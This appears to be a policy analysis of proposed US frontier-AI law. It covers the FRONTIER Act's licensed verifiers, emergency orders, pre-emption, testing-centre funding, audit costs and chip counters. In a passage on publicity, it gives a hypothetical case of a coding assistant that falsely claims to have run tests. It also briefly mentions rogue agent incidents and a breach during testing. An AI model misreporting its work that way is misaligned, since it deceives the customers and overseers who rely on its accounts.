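To get a licence, a verifier has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. They also get broad protection from lawsuits. Someone injured in a disaster could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

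The bill also gives someone other than the developer a say over redactions, a check that METR's assessment of Anthropic lacked. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction in a verifier's report is too broad, the Under Secretary has 30 days to read the original and rule on the redaction. The bill does not specify what happens next, but the Attorney General could presumably seek a fine or a court order against a developer that refused to restore the text.

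### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as California's SB 53, and "imminent" means present or impending. The process has five stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to correct the problem first, unless there is no time.
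2. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. It can stop the model's development, release or internal use, or only certain uses. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
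4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Before then the Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes new findings.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The deadlines are tight for both sides. If the developer requests a hearing on day ten and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain to issue a final order. But until a final order is issued, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business because of a decision by one official, who also controls the hearing.

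Breaking an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Ordinary violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the smaller maximum fine would be less than 2 per cent of its revenue and the larger about 18 per cent. At $1 million a day, a violation would have to last 600 days to cost as much as the EU's maximum fine for a company of that size.

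The order binds the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it works best on models that still run only on the developer's own machines. Even a severe penalty can't recover weights that strangers have downloaded.

The bill would also require all federal officials, including the president, to use this procedure whenever they restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make secret or informal licensing harder, although an administration could still cite other grounds for a restriction.

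A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and it covers only systems offered to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap because its emergency orders cover development and internal use.

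### The fight over state law

In return for these federal duties, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Overriding state law like this is called pre-emption. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Illinois, for example, could still refuse to buy unaudited models even if it lost its audit law.

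Companies want one set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that conflicting requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to AI law in general, since few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations.

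The timing is a more immediate problem. Nothing in the clause delays pre-emption, but the federal safety frameworks and audits would not be due until a year after enactment. Until then, the state duties could be gone with no federal ones in their place. One supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

The bill could also override state law permanently. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, warns that the bill doesn't tie pre-emption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could survive. The post says one sentence would fix this. The bill grew out of a June draft, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI assessed in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier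 AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. The sponsors have since narrowed the pre-emption clause, but they also dropped the draft's three-year limit, so pre-emption would now be permanent.

The administration has tried to curb state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court and denied some broadband funds to states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Butler is probably right about the law, but political pressure can still work. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable".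 The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

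After the Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan outlined a revised bill on 19 November that would override only weaker state laws, set up an Office of AI Security and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead alone. The full text was still unavailable on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

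Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will most likely have to reintroduce them. The Democrats hold 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

Even if the bill passed quickly, it would take time to have an effect. If the original text became law on 1 March 2027, the first compliance audits would be due by March 2028, the same year as those in Illinois. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due in late August 2027, and if Commerce licensed the first verifier on the day they were due, the very large developers would have another year to hire one.

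### Who should judge a model

The politicians disagree about who should decide whether a model is safe enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, favours a government agency. Obernolte and Trahan favour licensed private verifiers, and Trump would leave the decision to the companies.

A government agency doesn't depend on fees from developers, can handle classified information about weapons, and can follow up its findings with an order. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would take this furthest. It would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities before release and let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns.

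The usual objection is that governments lack experts and that politicians may interfere. Recent events at the Commerce Department illustrate the second concern. Its agents spent months investigating the cloud company Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. The department says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Whatever they find, the FRONTIER Act would give the emergency powers to the Commerce Secretary, who would also appoint the Under Secretary. An agency whose head had a fixed term and needed Senate approval would be better protected from political interference, though it would still have to compete with AI companies for staff.

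Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted private verification, argues that Congress should set the goal and let competing verifiers improve the methods, because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any statute can. The government would revoke the licences of verifiers whose work proved unreliable.

Competition for clients could also make verifiers lenient, because under the bill each developer hires its own verifier and there would be very few developers. If three verifiers split six developers evenly, losing one client would cost a verifier about half its income. Commerce could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers to developers and paying the verifiers from a common levy. There may also be too few qualified verifiers at first, and the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on whether the market could meet demand.

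The threat of losing a licence is weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose careless verification leaves a developer with a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. The verifier would still have about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), so officials can't rely on disasters to find out which verifiers are competent. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. Officials would learn much more by using this power regularly on randomly chosen cases.

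Companies know their own models best and can test them throughout training without sharing secrets with outsiders. The objection to relying on their tests is that nobody can make them act on the results. OpenAI's support for mandatory audits suggests that even a developer can see advantages in enforcement. A company that spends heavily on safety has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

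The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that measure what assessors want them to are still notoriously difficult to build. A government laboratory would face the same difficulty as a private one. Companies could reasonably do the first round of tests and licensed verifiers the second, but a public official should decide when the two disagree, because only an official can be made to answer to voters and courts.

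### When seeing is not enough

Suppose a licensed verifier concludes that a very large developer's model has poor safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, but that no disaster is imminent. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the following would happen:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary |
| 14 | The developer must describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
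| 21 | The verifier gives its opinion on whether that is adequate |
| 30 | The developer must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and redacted copy of the report |

If the developer plans only a token change and the verifier calls it inadequate, the developer still seems to have met every deadline. The bill has no general fine for rejecting a verifier's advice. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, which might reach the same conclusion. Officials could add the missing safeguard to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but only after a formal rulemaking. An emergency order would be unlawful until the danger was imminent, and by then it might be too late to prevent it.

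Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early. Trahan's revisions would provide one. The European Commission can already request mitigation when it has a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and can fine a provider that ignores the request.

Sometimes publishing a finding is enough to get the problem fixed. If an auditor reported that a coding assistant falsely claimed to have run tests in 40 of 4,750 tasks, its customers would have good reason to care and could switch to a competitor. The developer would probably fix the problem without being ordered to, since the repair should cost less than the lost sales. Publicity works well here because the people harmed are the company's paying customers and can understand the finding.

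These conditions don't hold for a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally. The model has no customers to lose, an accident would mostly hurt strangers, and the details may be too sensitive to publish. Investors might object, but they also profit if the developer gets ahead of its rivals.

It's hard to isolate the effect of publicity on companies, because they are often also responding to what legislators might do. Nvidia announced location checks for some foreign cloud providers on 30 November, after weeks of damaging news. But Huang was about to testify before the Senate, and Congress was close to requiring such checks by law.

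For risks that fall on outsiders, a legislature could add a power between a published report and an emergency shutdown:

> If an independent assessment finds a developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk inadequate, the regulator may order the developer to correct specified faults by a stated date. The regulator must give written reasons. The developer may appeal to a court within 14 days, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. A developer that disobeys may be fined a share of its worldwide revenue.

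The regulator will sometimes be wrong, and a mistaken order could delay a useful product for months. That is a reason to limit each order to specified faults and give the developer a quick appeal. A correction order is much less drastic than a shutdown, so officials could use it while the evidence is still uncertain.

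## Paying for, staffing and scheduling new levers

A regulator that can order a developer to correct its safeguards needs staff who can tell whether the correction works. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, makes a similar point about a proposed framework in which the US government's testing centre must evaluate frontier models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness depends on the centre's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

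Suppose the centre has 24 testers, each test occupies eight of them for 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. The centre can run three tests at a time. If five developers submit models on the same day, two will reach the public untested.

### What the government testers have to work with

The administration recently renamed the US centre from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brought the 2026 total to about $15 million.

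ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding, apparently counting the loan, and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

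Even the British institute's budget is small compared with the spending of the companies the institutes test. Anthropic (2026) proposed safety duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A developer that just met the spending threshold would spend 100 times CAISI's regular budget and about 12 times the British institute's.

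The extra British money may already be making a difference. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American work, because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June and some of its testing may be classified. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models.

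The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated what the centre would need to carry out its assigned tasks. A limited version that ran basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. About $52 million of the $84 million would go to technical staff. At roughly $350,000 per person, which covers a salary of $195,200 and other employment costs, that would pay for about 150 people. Computing would cost only about $6 million.

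The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a larger centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

The $300 million often mentioned for the US centre is a three-year total. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it comes from Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* and covers fiscal years 2027 to 2029. Roll Call reports that the centre could also keep fees from licensing private verifiers, but that its legal authority would end three years after enactment. The draft allows 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint a director. If both steps took the full time, the director would have about 31 months left, which is a short period for hiring specialists.

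Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills. H.R. 9363, which would write the centre into law, provides $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he offered an amendment to raise the figure accordingly but withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million.

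| Funding for the US centre | Per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, fiscal 2024–2026 | $10 million | Received |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | A House committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million | Estimate |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress decides |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | $84 million | Estimate |
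| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million for three years | The sponsors split up the draft |

A bill that authorises $100 million only permits the spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate law. The administration could act sooner. According to the Institute for Progress, about 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion research account at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, is flexible. Raising the centre's regular budget from $10 million to $84 million would take less than a tenth of that flexible portion, but would leave less for other research. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off investments, which could buy equipment but is a poor way to pay permanent salaries.

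### Hiring testers and protecting their work

Money will not solve the staffing problem if government pay rules stop the centre from hiring the right people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that expert testers could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants the centre to recruit them for "tours of duty". The June draft would have let the centre pay "critical technical experts" more than the normal government limits.

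Staff on short tours bring current knowledge, but they then return to the companies they have been testing. A centre that relies on them needs cooling-off rules and enough permanent staff to maintain its methods. To start quickly, it could borrow employees from other agencies, which can also pay it for evaluations. The Institute for Progress considers these measures too small to support even the limited version.

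Public funding removes the need to please a client, but it doesn't protect the centre from politicians. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the centre had no permanent head in early November. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some observers quoted by ABC News think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to suit the industry.

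A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish results on schedule would help with both. A multi-year budget would also make it harder to punish the centre for an unwelcome report.

### Who should pay the auditors

Audits cost little compared with what the largest developers spend. The top tier in the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year. A moderate-assurance audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimate at $1 million, would cost 0.03 per cent of that annual average. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If five developers each spent $3.3 billion a year, a levy of 0.5 per cent would raise about $83 million a year, almost enough for the equipped US centre.

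The choice between funding models should therefore depend mostly on independence and on how quickly the money can arrive.

| Source of money | Independence | Scale and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Client fees | Weak if the developer can choose and dismiss its auditor | Income rises with the number of audits, and work can start at once |
| Compulsory levy | Strong if a public body assigns the auditors | Can cover every large developer, but needs a statute |
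| Public grants | No dependence on clients, but open to political pressure | Depends on yearly budgets |
| Pooled industry money | Better than direct fees if the members can't control the grants | Can start quickly, but members can leave |
| Donations | Depends on the donors, and on the developers for access | Hard for most auditors to raise |

Donors have committed roughly $71 million to METR, about seven times CAISSI's regular annual budget, although some of that money may be for later years. But donations don't give METR a right to enter a developer's premises.

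Pooled money could come through a foundation that the proposed EPIC Act would create to support CAISI's parent institute. Companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects, while Congress would continue to fund the centre's core work. This division is sensible because a developer should not be able to pay for a test it is about to take.

A levy looks like the best permanent arrangement for compulsory audits. The developer would pay it regardless of what the auditor found, and the auditor would not depend on that developer for its next contract. The public body that assigned the work could still favour auditors who caused it no trouble, so the auditors need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards,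 subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want investors and insurers to help pay for public assessments of audit quality. Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits because they may have to pay for damage caused by problems an auditor missed.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private market while there are only about five frontier laboratories. A public team would also remove the need to license private firms. But it might be less independent if it were under the same kind of political control as CAISI. A levy-funded auditor could limit that risk by repeating part of the public team's assessment.

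In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which establish a framework for independent evaluations and audits of AI systems, according to The Standard's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory safety rules after rogue agent incidents*. The state could use these laws to test accreditation rules before Congress writes national ones.

### How much automation could save

Most of the cost of an audit is people's time. In METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff did about 27 person-weeks of work. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per person per year, that work would cost about $185,000, not counting the free tokens or Anthropic employees' time.

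Much of an evaluator's work is reading. After a test, someone has to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model solved the task properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. AI models can now do a lot of this reading, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

That investigation and GPT-6 Astra's audits of clinical models suggest that automated auditing is fast. But both auditing models made errors, and neither study established how much automation saves after accounting for the work people do to check the results.

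Suppose a limited audit costs $300,000, all of it for staff. At $1,400 per working day, that buys about 214 days. Suppose 100 of those days go on reading records. If an AI model reads everything, people re-read a tenth of it and false alarms take another 20 days, the auditor saves 70 days:

(100 − 10 − 20) × $1,400 = $98,000

This cuts the cost by about a third, but the saving disappears if the false alarms take 90 days. Buyers of automated audit tools should therefore ask how much human checking time a tool requires per correct finding, as well as how many flaws it detects.

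Reusing tests may save more. A suite of tests that takes six person-months to build costs about $175,000 in staff time. That is $17,500 per model if auditors use the suite on ten models, but $87,500 if they have to replace it after two. The Institute for Progress expects such tests to last for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for tests of frontier models, since developers can train on questions that become known and new models can soon do old tasks easily.

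Shared tools and standards would lower these costs for every auditor. For instance, a common format for agent logs would let an auditor use the same software at several companies. In March the US centre began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential. If this work succeeds, auditors could spend less time negotiating access to secret material.

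### How long the hardware would take

Automation can shorten an audit within months, but controls inside chips take years to develop and deploy. Aarne and co-authors, whom Ansari cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop counters that measure a chip's operations. Widespread deployment would take another four years. If work started in January 2027, the first suitable chips could be ready between July 2028 and January 2031, and in widespread use between July 2032 and January 2035.

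Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips without the counters. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The calculation below assumes that:

- sales continue to grow at that rate;
- the total stock of computing power grows at the same rate;
- no chips retire;
- nobody adds counters to old chips;
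- every chip sold after the switch has a working counter.

The share of computing power without counters n years after the switch is then:

1 / 2.5^n

After one year the old chips provide 40 per cent of the total, and after two years 16 per cent. The last assumption is probably the least realistic, because manufacturers rarely change every product at once. The final column of the table shows a slower switch, in which a quarter of new computing power has counters in the first year, half in the second, three-quarters in the third and all in the fourth.

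| Years after the switch begins | Total computing power (1 at the switch) | Without counters, immediate switch | Without counters, gradual switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 41% |
| 4 | 39.1 | 2.6% | 16% |

Another drawback of delaying the switch is that the stock of chips without counters multiplies by 2.5 each year. It would be about four times today's after 18 months of development, and about 39 times after four years. The slow programme would leave roughly ten times as much uncontrolled computing power as the fast one, which would be hard to bring under a later law.

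A small percentage of chips can also provide a large amount of computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten count roughly 20 million advanced chips, so one per cent is 200,000. If these were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A chip register would have to track the old chips for as long as they worked.

Some of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. If a fifth of the old chips retired each year, they would provide about 11 per cent of computing power two years after an immediate switch, instead of 16. But if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, their share would be 67 per cent after one year and 44 per cent after two. A delay would then matter less, since the old stock would grow more slowly before the switch.

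Another reason to start early, according to Ansari, is that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in about the time the technology takes to develop, which would make hardware rules harder to apply. Even by Petrie and Aarne's highest estimate, a working version of their separate guarantee processor would cost no more than one year of the funding for the US testing centre in the June draft. Governments can pay for this research without committing to controls that could switch chips off.

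### An order of work

Work on the levers that take longest to develop should start early, even though these levers will be the last to become useful. Governments can begin the research now, while using existing powers for simpler checks and writing the laws that other levers need.

| What it needs | Work | Who can begin | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing powers | Register of exported AI chips and their resale | US Commerce Department | Staff and accurate sales records |
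| Existing powers | Demands for documents and model evaluations | European Commission | Enough skilled testers |
| Existing powers | Limited audits, with trials of moderate-assurance ones | Public bodies, as a condition of buying AI | Access terms that developers will accept |
| A statute | Location checks on exported chips | Congress, then Commerce | Final votes and up to a year of rulemaking |
| A statute | Incident reports and protection for staff who speak to evaluators | State or national legislatures | Agreement on what counts as an incident |
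| A statute | Compulsory audits, a levy and correction orders | State or national legislatures | Industry opposition, and pre-emption of state laws |
| Research first | Power meters and re-run samples at a working data centre | A research funder and a cloud company | No measured rate of false alarms |
| Research first | Operation counters that resist tampering | Governments and chip designers | Years of development and deployment |
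| Research first | Audits that could rule out serious deception by the developer | Auditors and developers | Tamper-evident records and checks on hardware |

Among the tasks that need no new law, hiring should come first because all the others depend on it. The chip register should come soon after, since any chip the first count misses may stay untracked. Commerce can begin the register with exports and large cloud companies. Covering all chips sold within the United States might need a new law, because existing powers concern exports and transfers.

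A legislature with time for only one bill should probably start with incident reports and staff protections. These need fewer specialists than yearly audits, and they would provide evidence about which audits and safeguards to require next. Audit laws can follow in stages, because if every large developer needed an intensive audit at once, there would be too few qualified people to do them, and weak audit firms would be encouraged to enter the market.

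Research on data-centre checks should include a trial with operators who try to cheat. Running it for a few months at one site would show whether the false-alarm rates measured on single chips hold for thousands. Funders should pay for the trial before a treaty is agreed, because negotiators need to know what inspectors can verify.

### What would change the order

A convincing demonstration that firmware can add secure counters to existing chips would make hardware controls a much higher priority. The stock of old chips would then matter less, and a regulator could begin with cooperative domestic companies. If faster progress in AI made dangerous abilities seem likely before the first counters were ready in 2028, governments should instead put more of their money into testers, data-centre inspections and emergency powers.

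Reliable AI auditors would reduce the number of people needed to read records, so the main constraint would shift from staff to access. A law giving auditors a right of entry would then become more urgent than another hiring programme.

Politics could change the order within weeks. In early December, Congress had yet to pass the defence bill containing the chip-location requirement. Without it, Commerce would have to rely on export licences and Nvidia's sales contracts for longer. The incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and they could subpoena some documents without a new law. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, so states may be able to require audits before Congress does. A federal law could override those state requirements.

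The administration's position could also change. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, said in October that officials were considering how to verify companies' safety claims instead of relying on the companies' own reports. If the White House adopted that approach, it could redirect research money to CAISSI before Congress passed a larger budget. The centre would still need permission to publish its findings.
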